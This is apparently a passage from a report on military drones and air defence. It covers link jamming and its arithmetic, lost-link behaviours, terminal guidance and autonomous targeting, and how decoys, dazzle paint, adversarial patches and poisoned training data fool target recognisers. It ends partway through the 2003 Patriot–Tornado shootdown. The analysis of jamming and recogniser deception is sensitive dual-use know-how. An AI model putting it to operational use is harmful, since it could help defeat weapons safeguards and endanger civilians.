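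Delay matters much less for aborting a strike than for steering the drone. An abort command that arrives half a second late still works unless the drone was within half a second of impact when the command was sent. So a link too slow for steering may be good enough for supervision, provided that software can fly the drone. The supervisor would see a slightly old picture, which matters little unless the road is busy.

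When the link is intermittent rather than completely lost, engineers have to decide how long a silence must last before the drone treats the link as lost. If they set the threshold at one second, the drone will abandon attacks that its crew could have watched to the end. If they set it at ten seconds, the drone flies some 170 metres with nobody in control before its lost-link behaviour begins. Molloy advises commanders to assume that communications will be intermittent and reports will arrive late. The threshold therefore deserves as much attention as the behaviour it triggers, because a drone with sensible lost-link behaviour but a badly chosen threshold could still hit something its crew would have spared.

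### Why links fail near the target

The standard measure of jamming is the jamming-to-signal ratio, J/S, which compares the strength of the two signals at the receiver. In free space, with nothing in the way, a signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. An engineering course lesson, *Objective 3.10*, calculates the power received from the operator and from the jammer and divides one by the other. Both signals arrive at the same antenna on the same frequency, so the wavelength and the receiving antenna's gain cancel out. The lesson gives the result as signal over noise. Turned over, it is:

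J/S = (Pⱼ × Rₒ²) / (Pₒ × Rⱼ²)

Here Pⱼ and Pₒ are the effective radiated powers (transmitter power multiplied by antenna gain) of the jammer and the operator, and Rⱼ and Rₒ are their distances from the drone.

Suppose the two powers are equal, and the drone is 10 km from its operator and 1 km from a jammer. The powers cancel, leaving 10² divided by 1², so the drone receives the jammer 100 times more strongly than its own operator. Engineers would call this 20 decibels. If the jammer is 11 km from the operator and the drone flies straight towards it, the ratio changes like this:

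| Distance from operator | Distance from jammer | Jammer's strength compared with the operator's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 9 km | 0.05 times |
| 5.5 km | 5.5 km | Equal |
| 8 km | 3 km | 7 times |
| 10 km | 1 km | 100 times |
| 10.5 km | 0.5 km | 441 times |

The link can survive a jamming signal stronger than the operator's. The radio in the lesson's example needs a signal at least 0.06 times as strong as the noise, so it can tolerate a jamming signal about 17 times stronger than the operator's. A drone with that tolerance would keep its link until it was roughly 2.2 km from the jammer. To hold the signals equal at 1 km, the operator would need 100 times the power, which would also make the operator much easier to find.

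Defenders put jammers near the things they want to protect, and often on them. Watling, for example, describes vehicles that carry their own electronic countermeasures. As the drone descends, trees, buildings and rising ground are also more likely to block its line of sight to the operator's antenna. Links therefore tend to fail in the last part of the flight, when the pilot gets the closest look at the target and when a late change, such as the ambulance's arrival, would matter most. A crew that planned to confirm the target on final approach may lose the link before it can do so.

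The video link's receiver, by contrast, is with the crew, about 11 km from a jammer beside the target and 10 km from the drone. If the jammer and drone transmitted at equal power, the jamming signal would reach the crew's antenna at 0.8 times the strength of the video. A jammer with ten times the drone's power would be about eight times stronger than the video, still far short of its advantage at the drone. On this simple calculation, a jammer at the target is likely to cut the commands first, while the pilot still receives video. A jammer closer to the front line would disrupt the video more effectively.

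The formula leaves out terrain, antenna height and the reflection of radio waves off the ground. Warrington uses a formula for low antennas that includes reflection, in which signals weaken with the fourth power of distance. If the operator's and jammer's antennas were the same height, the 100-fold advantage would become 10,000-fold. In his worked example, the signal from a jammer 4 km from a radio is about twice as strong at the radio as the signal from a friendly transmitter 3 km away. The friendly transmitter could match the jammer by moving to within about 2.5 km of the radio, or about 1.9 km if the jammer were 1 km closer. This formula still leaves out hills and ground cover, either of which could shield the drone from the jammer or from its own operator.

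The simple ratio also assumes that the drone's antenna receives equally well from the operator's direction and the jammer's, and that the jammer puts all its power on the frequency the link is using. Designers of jam-resistant radio links try to make both assumptions false.

### Keeping the crew in contact

A frequency-hopping radio jumps between channels in an order that only the transmitter and receiver know. The American SINCGARS field radio changes frequency more than 100 times a second, according to *Objective 3.10*. A jammer that can't follow the jumps has to spread its power over the whole band. If it covers 100 channels, it puts about a hundredth of its power on each, which would cancel its 100-fold advantage in the example. Another method, direct-sequence spread spectrum, spreads the signal across a wide band so it resembles noise to anyone without the code.

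If these methods work, the crew keeps the video feed, control of the steering and the ability to abort. The advantage tends not to last. In 2023 most Ukrainian FPV control links used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. Molloy reports that operating frequencies later spread from 300–400 megahertz up to 1,200, a wider range than the available jammers could cover. Yas told Altman that when Russian forces find a way to jam a channel, they quickly copy the method across their army, and his unit has to switch channels again.

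Relays shorten the distance the signal has to travel. A relay 1 km from the drone, with the same power as a jammer 1 km away on the other side, brings the ratio of jamming to signal back to one. Yas's unit lands a repeater on the roof of a building before sending another drone inside, and he described the resulting picture as perfect. Russian developers have turned some Molniya fixed-wing drones into motherships for smaller ones, according to the Institute for the Study of War. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how Russia now uses mesh networks, in which each drone can pass on signals for others, to guide long-range drones with live cameras to targets in Kyiv. This gives people more control than when such drones simply flew to coordinates, but whether it protects civilians depends on what those people choose to hit.

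Satellite internet and mobile phone networks can also serve as relays, but they can fail even without enemy action. The Hornet, a strike drone used by Ukraine, connects to its operator through a Starlink terminal. The signal can drop out during sharp manoeuvres or a steep dive, which is the last part of the attack, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).

Of all the responses to jamming, replacing the radio link with a fibre-optic cable preserves the most human control. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it that carries both video and commands, and jammers cannot disrupt the signal. If the crew sees an ambulance, for example, they can turn the drone away at any point before impact. Fibre also works in basements and tunnels where a radio signal would be lost.

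Fibre-optic drones are scarce. They made up no more than 15% of all drones along the line of contact in January 2026, a Ukrainian military analyst said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). Most units used them at ranges of 15 to 25 km, though some crews reached much further. Soldiers complained of long waits and defective batches. The spool weighs more than a kilogram, so the drone can carry less explosive, and the fibre can snag or tear. Ukrainian soldiers in the wooded parts of Kursk shot down fibre drones with shotguns because the pilots had to fly slowly to protect the cable, one of Molloy's interviewees said. The price of a 50 km spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, The Kyiv Independent reports, while an ordinary radio-controlled FPV can cost as little as $350.

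The cable doesn't protect the crew either. Ukrainian soldiers once followed fibres back to a Russian drone base and struck it, according to CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields*.

In May 2025, Yas gave the most direct comparison of the two kinds of link. He estimated that a fibre-optic drone had a 50% or higher chance of reaching its target, and that a radio drone's chance could fall to 30%. These are one commander's estimates, and he blamed crowded frequencies as well as jamming for the radio drones' lower rate. Perhaps half the fibre drones still failed, because of torn cables, pilot error, faulty parts or enemy fire. Ending the jamming would therefore not have brought most of the failed radio drones to their targets, which matters when a manufacturer presents autonomy as the cure for a low hit rate.

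### Handing the last stretch to software

With terminal guidance, the pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it. Soldiers often call this "pixel lock", because the simplest versions follow a patch of the image from one frame to the next. Jamming the link after this point no longer makes the drone miss, because the drone needs no further instructions.

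When jamming cuts the link, a weapon with terminal guidance can still attack the target its crew chose, but the crew can no longer cancel the attack. If the link holds, the pilot can still watch and cancel it, so terminal guidance does not itself remove control.

The tracking has often been poor. Ukrainian operators told Watling in 2025 that it worked well against air-defence systems, other drones and jammer antennas, which have fairly regular outlines. Against most other targets, one experienced officer said, it caused a "massive reduction in effectiveness", and his pilots would use it only after losing video. This is useful evidence because the operators had every reason to want a solution to jamming.

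By August 2026 the technique had spread. 24 Канал reported that Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment and a former operator, said a large share of modern Ukrainian drones could lock on to a target. He also said the operator still made the final choice of target. Wider use does not prove that the tracking has become reliable. Neither Zhluktenko's account nor the manufacturers' product descriptions gives the rate at which a tracker loses its target or settles on the wrong one, which matters more to the people near the truck than the share of drones with the feature.

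A drone that selects its own targets can work even if jamming starts before anyone has seen a target, but no person has looked at the particular object it attacks. Soldiers in Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have described using Bumblebee drones that can identify a target from a stored library, lock on and strike, with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Russia has also used drones that select their own targets, including one that killed three people. Such weapons are still a small part of the war. McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September, in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating there within a few years.

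Jam-resistant radios, relays and fibre-optic cables are meant to keep a person involved until impact. Terminal guidance lets a weapon finish its attack if the operator loses contact after choosing the target, and autonomous selection lets it attack even if contact is lost before then. Cost pushes armies towards terminal guidance and then autonomous selection. A camera and a small processor add little weight, need no cable spool or relay crew, and don't have to be redesigned whenever the enemy finds a new frequency to jam.

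### What the drone does when the link is gone

Engineers have to program how a drone responds to losing its link, however good that link is. A jammed drone may land, hover or return to its starting point, according to a policy brief from CSDS (2026), a research centre in Brussels. An armed drone may also carry on to its target or look for another.

| Lost-link behaviour | Military cost | Danger to civilians |
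|---|---|---|
| Return | The attack fails, but the crew may get the drone back if it has enough battery and can still navigate | Low at the target; an armed drone flies back over whatever lies on its route |
| Loiter | The drone uses up its battery and is easier to shoot down, but the attack can resume if the link recovers | Low while it waits; depends on what it does when the battery runs low |
| Abort by landing or crashing | The crew loses both the drone and the attack | Usually low; explosives may come down near a house or a road |
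| Continue to the chosen target | Little, if the tracking holds | Grows with the time since a person last saw the target |
| Seek a new target | Little, even if nobody had chosen a target before the link failed | Highest, because no person has checked what the drone will hit |

Each of the safer behaviours has practical problems. Returning depends on navigation, which an enemy may also be spoofing. A small drone 10 km out may not have enough battery to return, and its crew may not want an armed one arriving overhead. Loitering makes sense if climbing a little would restore the link, but less so beside a jammer mounted on the target, unless the drone first moves away.

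If a drone continues after losing its link, the risk depends mainly on how long it flies unobserved. At 60 km/h the last kilometre takes a minute, and an ambulance at 50 km/h can cover more than 800 metres in that time. If the link fails 100 metres from the target, the drone flies unobserved for only six seconds. An instruction to "continue" covers both cases, though their risks are quite different. Engineers could write a rule that treats them differently, for instance by letting the drone continue only if the link fails in the last few seconds of flight.

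The main objection to the safer behaviours is that they make a weapon easy to defeat. If it always aborts when it loses its link, the enemy only has to jam the link. A cheap jammer on each truck would protect the whole column, and the side that programmed its drones to abort would lose both the drones and the battle for the road. The enemy would also have a reason to jam more widely. An army under that kind of pressure might abandon the abort rule within weeks.

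The objection is sound against a rule that every drone must abort, but it does not justify letting every drone act without restriction. A drone can defeat the jammer on the truck by continuing to the target a person chose, without being allowed to choose another. If jamming starts in the last kilometre, the drone is still acting on the pilot's decision about that truck, although that decision is now older. If the drone switches to a second truck, nobody has made a decision about that one. The Pentagon's former lost-communications clause made the same distinction for semi-autonomous weapons.

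Terminal guidance to a target the pilot has already chosen helps less if the enemy jams early. If the link fails five kilometres out, before the pilot has found a target, the drone must either abandon the attack or select a target itself. The military argument for letting it select is strongest in this case. Crews can reduce the problem while still choosing the target themselves. A reconnaissance drone can find a target such as a truck before the strike drone takes off, though the strike drone's tracker must then recognise that particular truck on arrival. Crews can also destroy the jammer first. Another of Molloy's interviewees said that his side often sent one drone to find and destroy the electronic-warfare station before the rest followed. Jammer antennas are also among the targets that terminal guidance handles best.

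Jamming also causes problems for the side that does it. Watling found that forces that don't coordinate their jamming inevitably disrupt their own drones and radios, which can make an operation fail. An enemy therefore can't jam everywhere all the time, and a crew that can wait may get its link back.

The distinction between continuing an attack and choosing a new target also depends on the tracker, which may switch to a similar truck by mistake. To preserve the distinction, engineers would have to make the drone abort when its tracker can no longer reliably identify the original target. This would reduce the number of hits and give the enemy a reason to use smoke and decoys as well as jammers.

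## How deception and changed conditions defeat target recognition and testing

If jamming cuts a drone's link while it is still searching for a target, it has only its own software to tell an army truck from a bread van. An adversary can defeat that software by changing what the sensor picks up, without transmitting anything. The same deception can mislead a pilot whose link still works.

### From sensor data to a target match

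A camera turns a scene into a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each point. The recogniser, the software that looks for targets in that grid, usually learns from labelled pictures rather than written rules. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, explained in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) that such software learns to associate shape, texture, markings and colour with each category of equipment. If nearly all the army trucks in the training pictures are green, the software learns to use green as one of the signs of an army truck.

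In flight, the recogniser draws a box around each possible object and scores how well the contents fit each category. The weapon then checks whether the best-scoring category is in its target profile and whether the score is above a threshold engineers have set. If a box scores 0.83 for "military truck" and the threshold is 0.7, the weapon has a match. The 0.83 measures resemblance to the training pictures, not the chance that the object is a truck. Something unlike any of those pictures can still score highly. A radar-hunting weapon such as the Harpy makes a similar comparison with radio signals.

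At a lower threshold, the software finds more trucks but also mislabels more vans as trucks. Researchers therefore summarise performance over many thresholds in a figure called average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. It is high only if the software finds most of the objects, labels them correctly and raises few false alarms. It usually depends on how closely the boxes fit the objects too, so a score of 57 does not mean that the software identified 57% of the vehicles.

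### Decoys, camouflage and borrowed vehicles

A decoy reproduces the pattern that a target recogniser is meant to detect. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reported in November that China was supplying Russia with growing numbers of inflatable models of military equipment to attract Ukrainian drones. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) describes false air-defence positions set up with mannequins along roads in occupied territory. The Ukrainian news agency UNN wrote that the mannequins were meant to distract drones that use machine vision. In December, Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy weapons left in plain view near real ones, which were much better hidden.

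Ukraine also uses decoys. Kolesnikov, writing in August 2026 for the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, described a drone operator's screen with several apparent targets, only two of which were real. The others were heat sources, a mock-up of plywood and canvas, and false radio emitters. An army therefore can't count on a thermal camera or a radio receiver to expose decoys that an ordinary camera misses. These reports show that both sides use decoys widely, but not how often software mistakes them for real targets.

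*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes the unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones that Russia has mixed with armed ones since 2024. Each carries a lens that makes it look much like an armed Shahed on radar. According to media reports, half of the drones in these attacks are decoys. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Maurin, who founded a company that makes decoys, says their effect on automated classifiers is his proposal, not an observed result. He also accepts that software trained on confirmed examples will identify a known decoy, so a decoy may work best the first time the enemy meets it.

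Camouflage can hide the visual pattern that recognition software relies on. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a recogniser on 360 pictures of 15 kinds of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They tested it on seven of those kinds, and its average precision fell from 86.6 on 190 pictures of plain vehicles to 56.8 on 303 pictures of vehicles under branches, netting or special coverings. Most of the pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were usually easy to see. The software mainly had difficulty telling similar vehicles apart. The seven kinds included the German Leopard 2 tank and the Russian T-90, so a weapon with this weakness might find a tank under branches but mistake which side it belonged to. A military recogniser with far more training data would probably do better, though drones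 also have to work from angles that make recognition much harder.

Russian crews have tried making trucks conspicuous as well. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes Ural and KAMAZ trucks with zebra stripes, which appeared in early summer 2026. Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, compared the paint to the "dazzle" camouflage of the First World War. A person can easily see a striped truck, but Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said in the Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the pictures the software learned from. The lab's later note, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), calls the underlying weakness "brittleness", a reliance on very specific features. This is expert opinion about a plausible mechanism, and neither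 Humphreys nor De Cubber reported how many drones the stripes had defeated.

An army can also avoid recognition by carrying its ammunition in ordinary vans. A recogniser that works from appearance cannot distinguish these vans from civilian ones, because the difference is in the cargo. Adding vans to the target profile would make every van in the district a match, while leaving them out would let the enemy's vans pass. A crew that has watched a van load at an ammunition dump has information about its cargo that no single picture contains.

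Recognition can fail badly without any deception. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of publicly available recognisers on new military footage from France and snowy Norway. The footage was private, so none of the software could have learned from it. The best recogniser reached an average precision of only about 30, even though the task was easier than a weapon's, since the researchers put tanks, cars and vans into a single "vehicle" category. These were civilian models, so the result doesn't measure any fielded weapon, but it is a warning against adapting commercial software cheaply.

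### Patterns and training data made to mislead software

An adversary who has a copy of the recognition software can calculate a pattern that lowers its scores, rather than guess that stripes will confuse it. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed such patterns, placed them on or around three real cars and filmed the cars from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. Across 7,351 frames, the recogniser's confidence that an object was present fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the car, the light and the placement.

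In simulation, patterns on the ground around a car cut the recogniser's confidence by about 86%, compared with 73% for a pattern on the roof. Outdoors, the roof pattern worked better. On the street, cars with a roof pattern kept 20–34% of the normal score, while cars with patterns around them kept 43–75%. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint spoil a pattern on the ground, whereas one on the roof moves with the car. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the recogniser, which was an older design, so their results are closer to an upper limit than to what an enemy could expect against an unknown weapon.

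Much of the other evidence comes from scale models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports "physical world" tests on a 1:18 model car, and *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 models. These tests leave out dust, engine heat and the shaking of a drone's camera. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) is more troubling for human control, although it works by editing photographs. Its camouflage blends into the surroundings and would not look odd to a person viewing the same picture, so a supervisor could not count on noticing that the software had been deceived.

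An adversary might also corrupt the training data, since developers often start from public pictures and models. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tried this on 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small marker to some training pictures and labelled everything in them as a military truck, so that the marker would later cause the same mistake. When they altered 20% of the training data, the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. At 40%, it succeeded up to 52% of the time, but performance on normal pictures fell from 94 to 72 on a scale that combines missed and false identifications. The damaged software also mistook many unmarked objects for trucks.

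A developer that checks its data and tests its software would probably notice such a clumsy attack, but a better one would be harder to catch. *DETOUR* (2026) explains that attackers usually want software that misidentifies objects when the trigger is present while "behaving normally on clean data". An acceptance test that never includes the trigger would find nothing wrong. The error in the Dutch experiment was also the more dangerous kind for civilians, because the software would identify a marked car as a military truck.

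### How the mix of vehicles changes the error rate

An adversary can make a weapon's selections less accurate without deceiving the recogniser about any vehicle. In an invented example, a recogniser detects 90% of true targets and wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles. On a road where 200 of every 1,000 vehicles are targets, it flags 180 targets and 16 of the 800 civilian vehicles, so 180 of its 196 selections, or about 92%, are correct.

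The enemy then moves most of its trucks to another road, leaving only 50 targets in every 1,000 vehicles. The same recogniser now flags 45 targets and 19 of the 950 civilian vehicles, so only about 70% of its selections are correct. In general:

share correct = (d × t) / (d × t + f × (1 − t))

Here t is the share of vehicles that are targets, d is the detection rate and f is the rate of false flags on civilian vehicles. The recogniser is as good as before, but the adversary has changed the mix of targets and civilian vehicles. If an army sent 100 drones to each road and every drone attacked its first match, the drones would hit about 8 civilian vehicles on the first road and about 30 on the second.

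| Traffic | Targets flagged | Decoys flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Selections that are real targets | Selections that are civilian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 targets, 800 civilian vehicles | 180 | 0 | 16 | 92% | 8% |
| 50 targets, 950 civilian vehicles | 45 | 0 | 19 | 70% | 30% |
| The same, plus 50 good decoys | 45 | 45 | 19 | 41% | 17% |

In the last row, the recogniser selects decoys as reliably as real targets. Fewer than half of its selections are now correct, but the share that are civilian vehicles has fallen because some weapons go to decoys instead. A single accuracy figure combines wasting a weapon on a decoy in an empty field with hitting a civilian vehicle and possibly killing the people inside, so a manufacturer should report these errors separately.

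Camouflage can endanger civilians too, even though it only hides real targets from the weapon. If netting cut the detection rate on the second road from 90% to 60%, about 61% of selections would be correct. A missed target does no harm to bystanders if the drone then stops searching, but if it continues, its next match is more likely to be a mistake.

Engineers can respond with a stricter threshold. If it lowered the detection rate to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, about 88% of selections on the second road, without decoys or netting, would be correct, but the weapon would miss three targets in ten. To choose the right threshold, the commander must know roughly what share of the traffic is military, and the enemy can change that share after launch.

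### What a clean test result can establish

Suppose testers show a weapon 300 civilian vehicles in separate trials and it flags none of them. If its true error rate were p, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The testers can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of error-free trials, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without an error.

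The trials have to be independent, and they are easy to overcount in video because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues used 3,316 frames from only 80 videos. If a recogniser tends to get a whole video right or wrong, a perfect result would be nearer to 80 successful trials than to 3,316, and would support a bound of about 4% on the error rate. Woo and Lee also used thousands of frames, which show only three different cars.

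The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. A test on three hundred vehicles on dry roads in July is weak evidence of how well the weapon will recognize the same vehicles in snow, which is why a written domain of use matters. Testers can repeat the test in snow, but an adaptive opponent is a harder problem because it looks for the weapon's weaknesses.

Suppose a target recogniser fails on one paint pattern in a thousand. In 300 trials with randomly chosen patterns, testers would have about a 74% chance of never seeing the failure, and they could honestly report a low error rate. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every truck, raising the failure rate from 0.1% to nearly 100%. The testers' result would still be correct, but only for conditions that nobody had chosen to defeat the weapon.

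An enemy can find such a pattern by comparing the trucks it loses with those that survive, or by studying weapons that crash or fail to explode. Ukrainian analysts examined the debris of a Russian Molniya drone and concluded that it had selected its target with AI, according to LB.ua. If a drone's computer survives, an enemy might be able to copy the recogniser and test patterns against it in a workshop. That would give the enemy close to the full knowledge that Woo and Lee assumed.

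### Red teams, onboard checks and retesting

A red team plays the enemy during testing. If it is free to repaint vehicles, build decoys and change the traffic, it can find failures that random trials would miss, and engineers can fix them before the weapon enters service. But the failures it finds don't give an error rate, and a team that finds none may just have had less time or imagination than the enemy. The team should also work outdoors, because one that had only simulated Woo and Lee's patterns would have put its effort into the less effective placement.

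Engineers can also have the weapon check whether a scene is familiar before it relies on a match. One method trains separate software to compress and rebuild ordinary pictures. The software rebuilds unusual pictures badly, so a large error serves as a warning. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues used this method to search training data for pictures with artificial markers. On their military image set, it gave a marked picture a higher warning score than a clean one about 94% of the time, but it barely detected the smallest markers. Three methods borrowed from factory inspection did no better than guessing on everyday photographs, probably because street scenes vary more than factory parts. Finding artificial markers in stored pictures is also a narrower task than checking in flight whether a battlefield scene is familiar.

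Such a check might well react to painted zebra stripes. The drone could then hold its attack, but that is what the enemy painted the stripes to achieve. A good decoy would pass the check, and so would a changed mix of traffic, since every vehicle on the second road in the invented example looks ordinary. Software could count vehicles over time and warn when matches become unusually rare, but a drone on a single short flight sees too few vehicles for this to work.

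Retraining can restore lost performance. Humphreys expected any one paint job to have a "brief shelf life", because engineers could retrain the software on thousands of pictures of dazzle-painted vehicles. The enemy can then repaint, and Euromaidan Press reports that swirling patterns had already appeared beside the stripes. A spokesperson for Brave1, the government's defence technology platform, described the same cycle from Ukraine's side.

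Each update can also make the software worse at something else. Stein and colleagues retrained their recogniser with pictures to which an AI image generator had added camouflage. These were the average precision scores:

| Training pictures | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vehicles only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
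| A quarter with generated camouflage | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Half with generated camouflage, after tuning the generator on real examples | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

The first update recovered less than half of the overall loss. It helped greatly with foliage and netting but lowered the score for multi-spectral coverings, which are meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. That drop could be due to chance, since it is based on 69 pictures and three training runs. The last row shows a clearer trade-off, with the best result for multi-spectral coverings but much smaller gains for foliage. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tuned their recognisers on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities. The tuning improved results on images taken from the air but worsened them on images taken from the ground.

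An update therefore requires repeating the old tests as well as testing against the new paint. That takes time, and a crew can repaint a truck in an afternoon. An army that retests everything will often be fighting with software that hasn't been updated for the enemy's latest changes. If it skips the tests, it won't know which old mistakes have come back. One compromise is to give the new version a narrower target profile until the full tests are finished.

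### Whether machines identify targets better than people

People also misidentify many targets. A drone crew near the front may be exhausted, frightened or angry, and may have a few seconds to judge a shaky picture. Software doesn't lose concentration or fire early out of fear. It can process heat and radar data that people read poorly, and an army can let a drone wait for a better look when it could not ask a soldier to take the same risk. A fair assessment would compare the machine with how people perform in war, not with an ideal observer.

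People are also easy to deceive. In January 2025, Maurin made a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk, pretending to be in a nearby trench and asking for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to check the trench, apparently with a prisoner. The deception required only a radio, and it revealed who held the position.

But people use context that a recogniser may lack. They can ask why a launcher is standing in the open, whether tracks lead to it and whether anyone ever visits it. Rossiyskaya Gazeta credits Russian operators with sorting real targets from false ones in this way of working, though it is a state newspaper and has reason to praise Russian soldiers. The striped trucks and the blended camouflage suggest that people and software often misread different pictures. Together they could catch more errors than either alone, if the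 person judges the picture rather than simply accepting the software's label.

None of the experiments described here shows whether people or software recognise targets better, because none measured how people did on the same pictures. To find out for a given weapon and place, testers would need to give trained crews and the software the same sensor data and the same time to decide. The crews should be as tired and busy as they would be in the field. The scenes should come from the intended area and contain decoys and civilian vehicles in realistic proportions, and a red team should be free to adapt its tricks to both the crews and the software. Testers should let both answer "unsure", and should count missed targets, wasted weapons and civilian vehicles mistaken for targets separately.

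Comparing the error rates of crews and software requires large samples. If crews wrongly flagged 2% of civilian vehicles and the software 1%, testers would need to show each of them roughly 2,300 independent civilian vehicles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A result from open steppe would not apply to a town, where buildings partly hide vehicles and more of them are civilian.

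A test for a drone with no link should compare the crew's judgement at the moment the link fails with the software's judgement when the drone arrives, because nobody can give a second opinion once the link is gone. Testers could show the crew a picture that is a minute old and the software the current one. The software might be better at noticing an ambulance that has just pulled up, even if the crew is much better at recognising a truck.

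## How speed and numbers reduce a human supervisor's choice

A supervisor with a working link, an accurate picture and an abort button can still have too little time to use them. An adversary can cause this by attacking very fast or with many weapons at once. Air and missile defence crews have faced this problem for decades, and official inquiries have examined several of their mistakes in detail.

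### The seconds available for a decision

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 km away, flying straight at the ship. The missile arrives in about 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 28 seconds at 900 metres a second. If twenty of the slower missiles arrive together and one officer considers them in turn, the officer has about four seconds for each.

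The officer cannot use all of that time. The radar and its software need a few seconds to establish a track and classify it, and reports and orders take time to pass between people. The interceptor also has to meet the missile at a safe distance. In this invented example, detection and communication take ten seconds, the interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second, and it must hit the missile at least 7 km from the ship:

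| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to impact | 83 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Last 7 km, when interception is too late | −23 | −8 |
| Interceptor's flight to 7 km | −7 | −7 |
| Detection, classification and messages | −10 | −10 |
| Left for a person to decide | 43 seconds | 3 seconds |

In general:

decision time = (R − r) / v − r / u − s

Here R is the range at detection, r is the minimum safe distance for interception, v and u are the speeds of the missile and the interceptor, and s is the time lost to detection and communication. The officer has about two seconds for each missile if twenty slow ones arrive, but only about a seventh of a second for each if they are fast, which is too short for a person even to press a button.

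The attacker influences most of these terms. A low-flying missile stays hidden behind the horizon for longer. If the ship first detects the slower missile at 15 km instead of 25 km, the decision time falls from 43 seconds to about 10. Jamming the link between the ship and its headquarters delays messages. The defender can regain some time by using a radar aircraft with a longer detection range or a faster interceptor.

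Dividing the time by twenty makes sense only if the officer judges each missile separately. An officer who sees twenty fast objects approaching from an enemy coast could reasonably make one decision about all of them. That works where there is no other traffic, but it is dangerous if one of the twenty is a friendly aircraft returning.

### Choosing the mode, then supervising

Air-defence crews have little time during an attack, so they make the main decisions beforehand. A commander chooses the area to protect, the kinds of threat to engage and how much the system may do by itself, and the crew supervises the system once the attack starts.

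Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who had worked with the US Army's Patriot system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. If the operator is still deciding when time runs out, the system therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode.

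Patriot's designers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the airspace is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for the semi-automatic mode. According to Hawley, the Army emerged from the war very confident in Patriot, and then cut crews' training and staffed them with less experienced people. He also criticises the automatic mode for being nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement once it begins.

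### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile heading straight for it. The system sent a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It did, killing both men in a British Tornado that was descending towards its base.

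US Central Command blamed a failure of the Tornado's IFF equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, which had fired within its rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), agreed that the IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not show. But it treated the fault as one of several contributory factors:

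- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
- Instructors had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture.
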